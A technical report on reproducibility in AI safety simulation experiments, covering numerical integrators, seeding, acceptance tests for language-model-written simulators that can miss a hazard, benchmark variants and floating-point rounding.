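# Making simulation experiments in AI safety reproducible: integrators, seeds, logs, language-model synthesis and traceable results

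## What must be reproduced, and the example used throughout

A simulation experiment replaces a physical system with a program and measures how something behaves inside it. In AI safety research the program is often small and simulates, for example, a cart on a track, a pendulum, or a point moving in a plane, with a hazard that a controller or learned model may fail to account for. Such experiments cost little and let researchers provoke failures that nobody would want on real equipment. Their results also depend on a lot of code and on random numbers, so a reader who sees only the printed figures cannot tell a property of the system from a chance result of one run.

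The simulated system moves in small time steps, and the integrator is the numerical rule that computes each step from the previous one. A rollout is one simulated episode from an initial state under a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). Random choices come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that produces its whole sequence from one starting number, the seed. A sweep is a set of runs over a grid of parameter values and seeds.

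### Kinds of repetition

The simplest repetition is a re-run, which executes the released code again with the same configuration, seeds and software. In a re-implementation, someone writes new code from the paper's description and compares its results with the published ones. The original author or an outsider can do either, but they learn different things. An author who re-runs the code on the original machine tests whether anything uncontrolled affects the output. An outsider who re-runs it also tests whether the released files and instructions are enough without the author's help. A re-run repeats any programming errors, so neither person will notice them. A re-implementation can expose such errors, but if its results differ from the published ones, the cause may equally be an ambiguous description.

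Published papers use other words for these activities, and they use them inconsistently. Huang and Cetinkaya (2026), in *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation*, found that some disciplines treat "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms, while others give them contradictory meanings. For simulation research, they reserve "reproducibility" for identical results from the same data, code, steps and conditions, and use "replicability" for consistent results from studies of the same question that use their own data or different code. By these definitions, a successful re-run demonstrates reproducibility, while a re-implementation tests replicability even if it uses the original input data. "Repeatability" usually refers to researchers repeating their own calculations. Simulation practitioners also call runs of one unchanged model under different seeds "replications",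 so a paper may report a hundred replications without anyone else having repeated the work.

The standard of agreement varies too. Huang and Cetinkaya adopt three grades of equivalence from earlier work by Axtell and colleagues. Numerical equivalence means reproducing the exact reported numbers, which is possible for a random simulation only if the authors state the seeds. Distributional equivalence means that a statistical test cannot tell the two sets of results apart. Relational equivalence means only that the two models show the same relationship among their variables, for example a quantity that falls steadily as a population grows. Claims of distributional equivalence need some care, since a test with too few runs will fail to find a difference between almost any two models.

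Outsiders who try to reproduce a simulation seldom get far enough to compare numbers. In one survey cited in Huang and Cetinkaya's review, Jalali and colleagues looked at 1,613 simulation articles in health policy and epidemiology and found that almost half did not report the details of the model. Of the 100 they examined closely, about two supplied modelling code and discussed reproducibility. In transport research, Riehl and colleagues assessed more than 11,000 simulation studies and found that about 5 per cent came with any kind of repository. The review gives no comparable count for AI safety simulations.

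### The cart with a wall

This report illustrates these distinctions with a cart that can run into a wall, an example from a series of preprints by Javier Aguilar Martín in which language models write simulators of small control systems. The series documents its prompts, seeds, synthesized programs and known gaps in unusual detail. But it is self-reported, and every number in the cart paper came from one machine.

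Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, describes the cart by its position $x$ and velocity $v$. At each step a controller chooses an action $a$ between −1 and 1, a push to the left or the right. With a time step of 0.1, a gain of 3 and a drag of 0.3, the update is

$$v' = v + (3a - 0.3v)\times 0.1, \qquad x' = x + 0.1\,v'.$$

The update computes the new position from the new velocity, so it is the semi-implicit Euler method. From rest at $x=0$, a full push to the right gives $v'=0.3$ and $x'=0.03$ after one step. Using the old velocity instead would leave the cart at $x=0$. If the computed $x'$ reaches or passes the wall, the simulator sets the position to the wall's position and the velocity to zero. Each episode lasts 80 steps and starts with the cart at rest at a random position between −0.5 and 0.5.

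The cart receives a reward of about 0.3 per step when it is left of about $x=-6$. It would receive about 1.0 per step right of about $x=12$, but the wall is in the way. The experimenter sets the wall's position between $x=2$ and $x=10$, and it is at $x=8$ in the main experiments. A controller with information about the wall goes left and takes the smaller reward.

The controller is a standard planner that uses model-predictive control by random shooting. At every step it draws many candidate action sequences, simulates each one in its own model of the cart, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. Its performance therefore depends on the accuracy of its model. With the wall at 8, Aguilar Martín measured an average return (total reward per episode) of 17.77 when the planner had the true dynamics and 0.02 when its model lacked the wall. Random actions gave an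 average return of 0.53. Without the wall in its model, the planner hit the wall in all 20 episodes and kept pushing against it, because at each step its model predicted that the cart would coast through.

The preprint's main measure, the play cost, is the return lost through the wrong model, divided by the gap in return between the planner with true dynamics and random actions. With these returns, it is $(17.77-0.02)/(17.77-0.53)$, or 1.03. A value of 0 means that the wrong model did not reduce the return, and 1 means that the planner using it did no better than random actions.

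Two further benchmarks apply the same design to other dynamics. The pendulum swings under gravity and has a hard stop at a fixed angle, which serves as the wall. In the patch field, a point moves on a plane and freezes, with zero velocity, whenever its next position would fall inside one of two circular patches.

### A simulator that passes its test without the wall

In the full experiment, a language model writes the planner's simulator. It receives a text with the update equations, constants and reward, along with some observed transitions, and returns a Python program that predicts the next state and reward. A synthesis draw is one such attempt, including its later corrections, and the synthesized program is the resulting code. Aguilar Martín used two versions of the text, one of which omits the wall rule, so that the model can infer the wall only from the observed transitions.

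An acceptance test then decides whether the program goes to the planner. The test compares the program with 40 rollouts of the true cart under random actions, each 80 steps long, for a total of 3,200 transitions. Every predicted position, velocity and reward must match to within $10^{-9}$. If any transition fails, the language model gets its program back with a list of failures and may correct it, up to five times in the main runs. The tolerance can be this strict because the text gives the exact update equations. When the text also stated the wall rule, all 40 programs from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini passed without correction.

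The weakness is that a sample of 40 rollouts misses the wall more often than not, because random pushes carry the cart as far as 8 in only about 1.1 per cent of rollouts. For each model size, 10 of the 20 samples contained no contact with the wall. Every program written from those samples without the wall rule passed with a perfect score and then sent the planner into the wall. When the sample did contain a contact, both model sizes wrote the correct rule every time at this wall position. The language model could therefore express the wall, but in the failed cases neither the evidence nor the test included it.

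The test's second limitation is that it uses the same transitions that supply the examples and corrections, so it measures agreement with data that have already shaped the program. To see how much this matters, Aguilar Martín took 650 programs from several benchmarks that had passed on their own samples and tested them on fresh samples of the same size. Of these, 40 failed. Testing on a fresh sample is therefore an improvement, but the fresh sample can still miss the wall, as the first one did.

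A missed wall is a safety failure because the model passes the check and the planner then seeks out the place where the model is wrong, since the model falsely predicts a larger reward there. In a follow-up, *An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice*, Aguilar Martín (2026) argues that fences, containment shells and no-go zones have the same form in practice: a boundary where the ordinary rule of motion gives way to another. The follow-up keeps the 40 rollouts, the tolerance and the limit of five corrections, but replaces the wall with a ring that freezes anything entering it. A program that mistakes the ring for a solid disc is wrong about the whole interior. Neither the rollouts nor the plans can get inside, so the program still passes every test from outside, and its error does not change the planner's behaviour. The missed wall is dangerous because the planner can reach the place where the model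 is wrong.

The word "safety" needs some caution here, because the cart is not damaged or penalized when it collides, and the only harm measured is lost reward. Aguilar Martín also built all three benchmarks around the effect under study and acknowledges that they do not show how common it is in systems that other people specified.

### Which stages can replay

A re-run of this experiment passes through eight stages, and they differ in how far anyone can repeat them.

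1. A script writes the task description from the cart's equations and constants. Deterministic.
2. The true cart produces 40 rollouts from random starts and random actions. Random but seedable; the seed follows from the run's index by a fixed formula.
3. The script picks 30 of the 3,200 transitions, at regular intervals, as examples for the prompt. Deterministic.
4. The language model writes a program. This stage cannot be replayed.
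5. The acceptance test scores the program on all 3,200 transitions. Deterministic, as long as the program itself contains no randomness; the prompt asks for deterministic code.
6. After a failed test the language model corrects the program, and stage 5 follows again. The corrections cannot be replayed.
7. The planner uses the program to act in the true cart. Random but seedable, both in the starting position and in the candidate action sequences.
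8. Analysis scripts turn the stored results into tables and figures. Deterministic, except for resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which need a seed of their own.

Stages 4 and 6 are hard to replay because the requests to the GPT models carried no seed and left the sampling settings at the provider's defaults, so the same prompt can return a different program each time. Aguilar Martín therefore stores the synthesized program from every run, so that a second person can load it from the file and continue from stage 5. Calling the language model again costs extra and tests something different, namely whether the models tend to produce such programs.

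There is some evidence that the seedable part works as intended. Aguilar Martín regenerated the original rollouts from their seeds for the comparison with fresh samples, and in all 102 spot checks the stored program received the same accuracy as in the original run. This was the author's own re-run, and nobody has run the sweeps on a second platform. The claim that other machines would give results identical in every stored bit is based on an argument from the code.

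### Four kinds of safety claim

How much of this must replay depends on what the experiment is supposed to establish.

The claim that a failure can happen at all requires the least evidence. One case proves it, provided that others can replay the case. For the cart, they need the synthesized program, the sample on which it passed, the seed of the planning episode and the code of the true system. The call to the language model can't be repeated, but it doesn't need to be, because the program it produced is stored. For one pendulum program, the stored code alone is enough to show the error. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a simulator with the real stop at an angle of 1.4 and an imaginary second stop at −1.4. No rollout in the sample had swung that far the other way, and the program passed after one correction. The error was found by reading the code, since the preprint's automatic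 probe covers only the region of the real stop and gave the program a clean score.

A claim about how often a failure occurs needs many independent runs, which are easy to overcount. In the cart experiment, both model sizes received the same samples of rollouts, so their 20 wall-less programs rest on only 10 samples. Aguilar Martín therefore ran the larger model again on fresh samples to obtain 20 distinct samples. Anyone who repeats such a measurement with new seeds should expect a slightly different number. The preprint contains two estimates of the chance that a random rollout reaches the wall at 8: 0.0114 from 30,000 rollouts and 0.0103 from another 20,000. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so the second estimate reproduces the first in the distributional sense. Checking a rate that involves the language model afresh requires making new synthesis draws and comparing the proportions,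 because the stored programs are not enough.

When no failure occurs in $n$ independent runs, the failure rate may still be small but positive, so the useful result is an upper bound on that rate. Aguilar Martín uses the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, whose upper end for zero events at 95 per cent confidence is $3.84/(n+3.84)$. The planner with the true dynamics never touched the wall in 20 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.16 on its contact rate. With 2,000 runs and no event, the bound falls to 0.0019. In the pendulum example, none of 3,000 random rollouts made contact at the most distant stop, but the rate in a larger set of 30,000 was 0.0007. These results are consistent, because observing no contact in 3,000 rollouts does not show that contact is impossible. Anyone who wants to reproduce a claim of this kind needs to know the number of runs and their conditions,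 since a bound obtained under random actions does not apply to a planner that heads for the wall.

Pairing helps support a claim that one method is safer than another. Both methods are run on the same episodes with the same seeds, and their results are compared within each episode. This removes the variation that comes from lucky or unlucky starting positions. It also requires keeping the result of every episode, because the per-episode differences cannot be recovered from two averages.

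The cart shows why the individual results matter. With the wall at 8 and 100 paired episodes, random actions had a mean return 0.249 higher than the planner without the wall in its model (95 per cent interval 0.024 to 0.559), but the planner did better in 86 of the episodes. The median random episode earned almost nothing, while a few wandered onto the left plateau by chance, one of them for a return of 10.58, and raised the mean. Aguilar Martín therefore restricts the "below random" claim for the cart to the mean, although a later passage still describes the synthesized cart programs as performing worse than random, beside a play cost of 0.999, which is marginally better than random. The same comparison is clear on the patch field, where random actions did better in all 100 episodes. On the cart, the comparison between the planner with true dynamics and the one without the wall is far more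 robust, with a mean difference of 17.72 over the same 100 cart episodes.

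## Fixing the numerical integrator

The laws of motion for a cart or a pendulum are differential equations, which give the state's rate of change at every instant. A simulation advances the state in finite steps, and different integrators compute each step by different rules, so they produce slightly different motions from the same equations. Re-running released code applies the author's rule automatically, but a person or language model writing new code from a description needs the rule in writing, because the equations do not determine it.

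### Three update rules

Take a system with position $x$, velocity $v$, control $a$ and acceleration $g(x,v,a)$, and call the time step $h$. Explicit Euler computes both new values from the old state:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n + h\,g(x_n,v_n,a_n).$$

Semi-implicit Euler computes the velocity first and moves the position with the new velocity:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + h\,g(x_n,v_n,a_n), \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_{n+1}.$$

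Fourth-order Runge–Kutta evaluates the rate of change four times within each step and averages the results. If $s$ is the whole state and $\dot s = f(s,a)$,

$$k_1 = f(s_n,a_n), \quad k_2 = f(s_n+\tfrac{h}{2}k_1,a_n), \quad k_3 = f(s_n+\tfrac{h}{2}k_2,a_n), \quad k_4 = f(s_n+h\,k_3,a_n),$$

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + \tfrac{h}{6}(k_1+2k_2+2k_3+k_4).$$

A method has order $p$ if its error at a given time shrinks in proportion to $h^p$ as the step size $h$ decreases. Both Euler methods have order 1, so halving the step roughly halves the error. Runge–Kutta has order 4, so halving the step cuts the error to about a sixteenth. These rates hold only where the motion is smooth. If a cart hits a wall mid-step and stops abruptly, the higher-order method loses its advantage unless the program calculates the time of contact.

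Two methods of the same order can behave very differently over a long run. The energy of an undamped oscillator with $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = -x$ is proportional to $x^2+v^2$. Each step of explicit Euler multiplies this quantity by $1+h^2$. With $h=0.05$ the gain is 0.25 per cent per step, but after 200 steps the oscillator has 65 per cent more energy than at the start. Semi-implicit Euler conserves $x^2+v^2-hxv$ exactly, so its energy fluctuates a little but does not grow.

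An adaptive solver has no fixed step. At each step it computes two estimates of different order and treats their difference $e_i$ as the error in component $i$ of the state. It then compares these errors with an allowance built from an absolute tolerance $A$ and a relative tolerance $R$, commonly through

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{e_i}{A+R\,|s_i|}\right)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of components. If $E$ is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it goes back and tries a shorter one. The next trial step is typically about $0.9\,h\,E^{-1/(q+1)}$, where $q$ is the lower of the two orders, with limits on how quickly the step may grow or shrink. Near $x=8$, tolerances of $R=10^{-6}$ and $A=10^{-9}$ allow a position error of about $8\times10^{-6}$ per step, while near $x=0$ they allow about $10^{-9}$. The tolerances limit the estimated error of a single step,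 and these errors can add up over an episode, so a relative tolerance of $10^{-6}$ does not guarantee a final position correct to one part in a million.

### The cart under full thrust

The cart with a wall is simple enough to work by hand. Let it start from rest at $x=0$ with the wall at 8 and a full push to the right, $a=1$, throughout. With the constants of the benchmark, both Euler methods update the velocity by

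$$v_{n+1} = v_n + (3-0.3v_n)\times0.1 = 0.97\,v_n+0.3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_n = 10\,(1-0.97^n).$$

They differ only in which velocity moves the cart. Semi-implicit Euler adds $0.1\,v_1$, then $0.1\,v_2$, and so on. Explicit Euler begins with $0.1\,v_0$, which is zero. Adding up the terms gives

$$x_n^{\text{semi}} = n-\frac{0.97\,(1-0.97^n)}{0.03}, \qquad x_n^{\text{expl}} = n-\frac{1-0.97^n}{0.03}.$$

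| Step | Velocity before any contact | Position, semi-implicit | Position, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.0300 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.5910 | 0.0891 | 0.0300 |
| 3 | 0.8733 | 0.1764 | 0.0891 |
| 25 | 5.3303 | 7.7655 | 7.2325 |
| 26 | 5.4703 | 8.3126, contact | 7.7655 |
| 27 | 5.6062 | at the wall | 8.3126, contact |

With explicit Euler, the cart reaches the same positions as with semi-implicit Euler, but one step later. In a 26-step episode, the cart therefore collides under semi-implicit Euler but not under explicit Euler, even though the equations, constants, starting point and actions are the same.

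For constant thrust the differential equation has an exact solution,

$$x(t) = 10t-\frac{100}{3}\left(1-e^{-0.3t}\right),$$

which puts the cart at 7.947 after 2.6 seconds, the time of step 26, and at the wall after about 2.610 seconds. Explicit Euler thus gives the correct verdict for 26 steps, though its position is 0.18 too low. Semi-implicit Euler is 0.37 too high. The benchmark's own episodes last 80 steps, and under full thrust both methods reach the wall long before the end. The verdict depends on the integrator only because the 26-step episode ends so close to the moment of contact.

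### Two places to pin it

Pinning an integrator means specifying its method, step size, update order and event rule in writing. An experimenter can pin the integrator for the experiment, so that every rollout and planning episode uses the same one and a re-run is comparable with the original. The experimenter can also pin it in the specification given to a language model, so that the program the model writes uses it too. Pinning it there also affects what the acceptance test measures.

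Aguilar Martín fixes the integrator in both the simulator and the specification, and the script takes the specification's constants directly from the simulator so that the values cannot differ. The first transition in the table shows why the specification needs the update equations. If it gave the gain, the drag and the step of 0.1 but not the update order, a language model could reasonably write explicit Euler. Its program would predict a position of 0 after the first step, but the true position is 0.03, so the error would be 30 million times the tolerance of $10^{-9}$.

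The first step is not special. Away from the wall, the two methods predict positions that differ by $0.01\,|3a-0.3v|$. This exceeds the tolerance unless the acceleration is almost exactly zero, which random actions practically never produce. The program would therefore fail on nearly all of the 3,200 transitions, whether or not it contained the wall, so a rejection would give no information about a missing hazard. The language model might work out the update order from the failed transitions, but it would use some of its five corrections to do so. Even a perfect solution of the differential equation would fail, because the exact position after 0.1 seconds is 0.01485. Runge–Kutta agrees with that value to within $7\times10^{-9}$, and this difference alone is larger than the tolerance. Aguilar Martín does not discuss this counterfactual, but reports that when the specification includes the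 equations, correct programs match the true cart to the last digit, so the strict tolerance does not reject them.

Another option is to loosen the test's tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the explicit program would still fail on about two-thirds of random pushes near rest, but a position tolerance above 0.06 would accept its free motion everywhere, since the cart's speed cannot exceed 10. The looser test would still detect a missing wall whenever the sample contained a contact, because a missing wall causes a far larger error, up to about 4.2. When Aguilar Martín varied the tolerance from $10^{-9}$ to 0.3, the chance that a random rollout revealed the missing wall did not change.

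A looser tolerance lets through small errors spread over the whole motion. At a tolerance of 0.01, a cart model with 3 per cent too much drag passed 99.7 per cent of simulated tests of 40 rollouts, though this error did not change the planner's return. A model with twice the correct drag failed all 300. A wrong integrator also causes errors throughout the motion. Stating the integrator and keeping the tolerance strict removes such errors from the comparison, so a program's score depends on the hazard, as long as the sample contains it.

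A known integrator also lets anyone compute, from a state and an action, where the system would have landed without the hazard. Any departure from that point shows that the hazard acted. Aguilar Martín uses this to label the transitions of the patch field. In the follow-up with the ring, Aguilar Martín probes each synthesized program on a grid of states and maps the states where its predictions differ from the plain integrator's. The shape of that set shows whether the program contains a ring, a disc or only a few isolated corrections.

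Fixing the integrator makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, because a real machine has no update equation to copy into a specification. When the equations are supplied, the free motion can mostly be copied, and only the hazard has to be inferred. The strict tolerance also favors programs over neural networks, which fit data only up to a residual error and would fail at $10^{-9}$ for that reason alone.

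### Controllers on an integrator they were not trained with

Controllers trained for standard benchmarks show the same sensitivity as the cart's contrived 26-step episode. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) trained controllers under one integrator and tested them under another. Their first benchmark was the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. A motor has to swing the pendulum upright and hold it there. The original code uses semi-implicit Euler with a step of 0.05 seconds.

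They trained a deep neural network and derived simpler controllers from it, namely short algebraic formulas tuned to improve their returns and a network with only 10 neurons. They also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues published in 2021. Each controller ran for 100 episodes under each combination of integration method and time step. The best possible return is 0.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 (training) | Explicit, 0.05 | Semi-implicit, 0.025 | Explicit, 0.025 |
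|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |

The deep network and the published formula perform almost equally well under the training integrator, but under explicit Euler with the same step size, the formula's average return is about five times worse than the network's. An evaluation on the original simulator would not have shown this difference.

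The two half-step columns need more care because halving the step doubles the number of rewards per second of motion. Under semi-implicit Euler, every return roughly doubles in size, even the deep network's. The published formula's return goes from −150 to −318, and most of that apparent decline comes from adding up twice as many rewards. Under explicit Euler, only the deep network's return doubles. The formulas' returns grow in size by about 40 to 55 per cent and the 10-neuron network's shrinks slightly, so these controllers do better per second of motion at the shorter step. Cyranka and colleagues describe the formula's performance as changing dramatically in both tests, but the averages support this much better for the change of method than for the halved step. They also set the control interval equal to the time step, so halving the step makes the controllers act twice as often and changes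 their timing as well as the numerical error.

The extra energy that explicit Euler gives an oscillator may explain part of the damage, but not all of it. In the second benchmark, a moving cart has to swing up a pole. The original code uses explicit Euler with a step of 0.01, so semi-implicit Euler is the unfamiliar method. After the switch, the deep network's return hardly changed, from 382.9 to 381.2, while a formula's return fell from 334.3 to 220.2 (higher is better). The formulas lost performance whichever way the integrators were swapped, which suggests that their tuning depended on the particular update rule.

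To find out what went wrong in the poor episodes, Cyranka and colleagues searched for starting states from which the controller never succeeds. They then proved that some of the resulting motions repeat forever. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value and carries that range through the calculation, so a proven orbit cannot be a product of rounding. For the published formula, they proved that repeating orbits that never reach the upright position exist under semi-implicit Euler with steps of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.001, and under explicit Euler with the same steps and 0.05.

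These orbits persist under both methods as the step shrinks to a thousandth of a second, so they are unlikely to be artefacts of a coarse solver. Yet in 100 simulations with the training integrator, started at rest from different angles, the same formula brought the pendulum upright every time. The failure appeared only with finer steps, which limits how far a single pinned run can be trusted. However, finer steps also meant more frequent control, which may have contributed to the failure.

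Changing the solver does not find every failure either. The gradient-tuned formula has a proven repeating orbit even under the training integrator, which its average return of −207 does not reveal. The search also found runaway motions for the deep network in the cart-and-pole task, at half the original step and with the usual rule for ending an episode switched off. Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that controllers become more robust as their number of parameters grows. Two small benchmarks and a handful of controllers are weak evidence for this, but they show that a good average under one integrator does not always carry over to another.

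### One benchmark name, different dynamics

The name "cart-pole" covers more than one system, though researchers often report results on it without saying which they used. The best-known version is Gym's CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. In *All On-Board*, Nesbit, Michel and colleagues (2026) used the original source code to rebuild it for Loihi 2, an Intel chip whose circuits imitate spiking neurons. They specify the Euler method with a fixed step of 0.02 seconds, a 1-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole 1 metre long, and a push of 10 newtons in either direction. An episode fails when the cart is more than 2.4 metres from the centre or the pole leans by more than 0.2095 radians. They do not state whether the position update uses the old or the new velocity, a choice that was enough on its own to reverse a verdict for the cart with a wall.

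The chip has no sine function, so Nesbit and colleagues replaced the sine with a straight line, $0.98214\,\theta$, and approximated the cosine and division as well. By their calculation, these approximations change the pole's angular acceleration by at most 0.036 radians per second squared, and its angular velocity after one step by less than 0.001 radians per second. This is small for a balancing task, and they show agents trained on the chip running in the original Gym environment. But the two versions would count as different systems under an acceptance test with a tolerance of $10^{-9}$.

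*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark suite for comparing safe control methods, includes a cart-pole with the same frictionless equations of motion as Nesbit and colleagues use. But the suite simulates the cart in PyBullet, a general physics engine. In the paper's speed tests, PyBullet runs at 1,000 steps per second, so 20 of its steps cover the same time as one CartPole step. The suite also supplies the equations in symbolic form, through the CasADi library, so that a controller can plan with them. A user who turns these equations into a step-by-step prediction has to choose an integrator for them too. The planner's predictions can then differ slightly from the simulated cart's motion even when nobody has added a disturbance.

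The swing-up task of Cyranka and colleagues uses a different cart-pole again, with friction, a cart and pole that each have mass 0.5, and explicit Euler with a step of 0.01. A result on any of these systems may well hold on the others, but their shared name is not evidence that it will. An author using safe-control-gym needs to report whether PyBullet or the symbolic model produced the trajectories, along with the control and physics frequencies. Maintainers can change these settings between releases without changing the name, so the author should cite the version that ran and look up the integrator in that version's source code.

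### What the description must contain

A reader should be able to compute the first few transitions by hand from the written description. For that, it needs the following.

- The method and the order of its updates, preferably as equations. "Euler" is ambiguous, as the cart shows.
- The step size. For an adaptive solver, this means both tolerances, any limits on the step, and the solver's name and version.
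- How long each control lasts. In the cart, an action stays constant for one step of 0.1 seconds. Control engineers call a constant value between updates a zero-order hold. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, which presents a controller that keeps road vehicles inside a permitted area, state that they impose their safety constraint on a numerically integrated zero-order-hold model. If the control interval is longer than the time step, the description has to give both.
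- Any clipping, and where it happens in the update. Gym's pendulum limits the motor command to ±2 and the angular velocity to ±8, and moves the angle with the limited velocity. If the velocity is 7.9 with the pendulum horizontal and the motor pushing the same way as gravity, one step raises it to 8.95 before clipping. A program that moved the angle before clipping would be off by 0.0475 radians after that single step.
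- How the program detects contacts and threshold crossings, and what it does next. It may look only at the position at the end of each step, or it may locate the moment of crossing within the step.

The last item deserves the most attention in a safety experiment because it defines the hazard. The cart stops at the wall's position, whereas the point in the patch field stays where it was before the step. Under the patch field's rule, the cart would stop on step 26 at 7.77 instead of 8.

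This choice also affects what anyone can learn from the data. Aguilar Martín tested how closely 20 samples from the patch field determined a patch, assuming it was a circle. Under the original rule, only 6 of the 20 samples narrowed both the centre and the radius to within 0.1. In a variant where the point stops on the patch's edge, all 20 samples contained three contacts that do not lie on a line, which determine the circle exactly.

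If the program checks for hazards only at the end of each step, a fast object can also jump over a thin one. Aguilar Martín rules this out for the ring by showing that the point cannot cross its thickness of 1.5 in one step. The point's speed cannot exceed the gain divided by the drag, which is 10, so it moves at most 1.0 in a step of 0.1 seconds. With a step of 0.2 seconds, the limit would be 2.0, and the proof that nothing can get inside the ring would fail.

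### Solver names that software can read

Systems biologists, who simulate networks of chemical reactions in many different programs, have developed a standard file format for this information, the Simulation Experiment Description Markup Language (SED-ML). A SED-ML file describes the whole experiment, including the models and any changes to them, the simulation algorithm and its settings, the tasks that pair a model with a simulation, how to process the results, and which plots or tables to produce. Smith, the corresponding author for Level 1 Version 4 of the format, counts more than 20 simulation tools that support it. That version added many concrete validation rules that software can use to check a file.

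SED-ML names the algorithm with a term from KiSAO, the Kinetic Simulation Algorithm Ontology, which catalogues simulation algorithms and their parameters and outputs. Two programs can then refer to the same method even if their menus call it different things. KiSAO is still in active use. BioPortal's *Kinetic Simulation Algorithm Ontology* (2026) lists its status as "production" and its latest upload as 2 June 2026, and Ontobee's *Kinetic Simulation Algorithm Ontology* gives the version as 2.34. KiSAO's maintainers also publish a matrix of which algorithms can substitute for one another, which helps someone whose software lacks the original solver. For testing a safety result, however, a method with different numerical errors is more informative than a near-equivalent.

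SED-ML would probably be more trouble than it is worth for a cart experiment, because its models and tools come from biology and the author would still have to write out the planner and the wall rule. A small configuration file can easily apply the same idea. It can list the method, step, update order, control interval, clipping limits and event rule under fixed names, and the simulator can read its settings from it. The author then has one place to change a setting, and the published description will match the code that ran.

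### Testing whether the verdict depends on the solver

A reasonable objection to pinning the integrator is that everyone who repeats an experiment also repeats its numerical errors, so agreement between runs can make an artefact look like a solid finding. In the 26-step cart example, every re-run with the pinned semi-implicit method would show a collision, although the differential equation puts the cart short of the wall. Adding benchmarks that use the same method does not help. Aguilar Martín's cart, patch field and ring all use semi-implicit Euler, so agreement among them is no evidence that the choice of integrator is unimportant.

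The pinned run serves as the reference, and the test is to change the solver deliberately. Without a fixed reference, nobody could tell whether a different result came from the integrator or from something else. For the cart under full thrust, the test gives the following results, with positions calculated as if the wall were not there.

| Time step (s) | Semi-implicit: position at 2.6 s | Semi-implicit: first contact | Explicit: position at 2.6 s | Explicit: first contact |
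|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.313 | 2.600 s | 7.766 | 2.700 s |
| 0.05 | 8.129 | 2.600 s | 7.857 | 2.650 s |
| 0.025 | 8.038 | 2.600 s | 7.902 | 2.625 s |
| 0.0125 | 7.992 | 2.6125 s | 7.924 | 2.625 s |

Both columns of positions approach the exact value of 7.947, and each halving of the step removes about half of the remaining error, as expected for first-order methods. Someone who halved the step only once or twice with semi-implicit Euler would still find a collision within 2.6 seconds and might call the verdict stable, but a third halving reverses it. Switching to explicit Euler or Runge–Kutta reveals the problem immediately, and Runge–Kutta gives 7.947 even at the original step. Changing the step and changing the integrator can therefore reveal different problems, so a verdict with little margin should be checked both ways.

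No new simulations are needed to see how changing the integrator affects random rollouts in the 80-step benchmark. The velocity update does not depend on position, so with the same random actions, the cart under the explicit method stays one step behind the cart under the semi-implicit method until it touches the wall. Switching to the explicit method can therefore remove only contacts that first occur on step 80. The share of random rollouts that reach the wall, about 1.1 per cent, can fall slightly but cannot rise, and the main reason the acceptance test misses the wall remains. This argument covers fixed sequences of actions from rest. A planner's actions depend on the state, so its episodes need to be rerun.

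The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a method and a step before looking at the safety result. The step should be short enough that nothing can cross the thinnest hazard between two checks.
2. State the items listed above, in the paper and in any specification for a language model, and include one worked transition that a reader can check.
3. Halve the step and keep everything else the same in physical time. An action that lasted 0.1 seconds should now last for two steps, with the same random value, and the episode should have the same duration in seconds. Weight each reward by the length of its step, so that returns do not double merely because there are more of them. Continue halving until the verdict and the time of first contact settle.
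4. Swap the method at the original step, with the same starting states and actions. If a planner is supposed to know the true dynamics, change the integrator in its model as well, since otherwise the test measures a mismatch between model and system. For a controller trained under one integrator, also test it without retraining, as Cyranka and colleagues did.
5. Report the verdict for every variant along with its margin, such as the closest approach to the wall or the time of first contact. If the verdict changes, the finding holds only for the stated integrator. For the 26-step cart, the accurate report is that contact comes between 2.60 and 2.70 seconds depending on the solver, and that an episode ending at 2.6 seconds cannot settle whether the push is safe.

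## Fixing the software and hardware under the solver

Pinning the integrator determines which formulas the program evaluates, but the computer still rounds almost every result. The rounding depends on the mathematical library, the compiler, the processor and sometimes which thread finishes first. Two runs with the same equations, code and seeds can therefore differ in the last digit. This difference soon changes the outcome in some systems but stays harmless for the whole episode in others.

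### Where the last digit changes

Most scientific programs store numbers in double precision, a floating-point format that keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Every addition rounds its result to the nearest number the format can hold, so floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of terms can change the sum. For example, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. The gap here is only about $10^{-16}$, but when numbers differ greatly in size, the smaller one can be lost entirely, as in $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$, which gives 0 instead of 1.

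The mathematical library can also change the results. IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all processors follow, requires exact rounding for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. It only recommends exact rounding for functions such as the sine and the exponential, so two libraries may return sines that differ in the last digit. This can affect a simulated pendulum, which needs a sine at every step, but not the cart, whose motion needs only basic arithmetic.

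Many processors can also compute $ab+c$ in a single fused operation, which rounds once where separate instructions would round twice. For example, in $0.1\times10-1$, the stored value of 0.1 is slightly too large. A separate multiplication rounds the product to exactly 1, and the subtraction leaves 0. The fused operation doesn't round the product, so it returns $5.6\times10^{-17}$. Whether the operations are fused usually depends on the compiler, so the same source code can give either answer after a compiler upgrade or on another processor.

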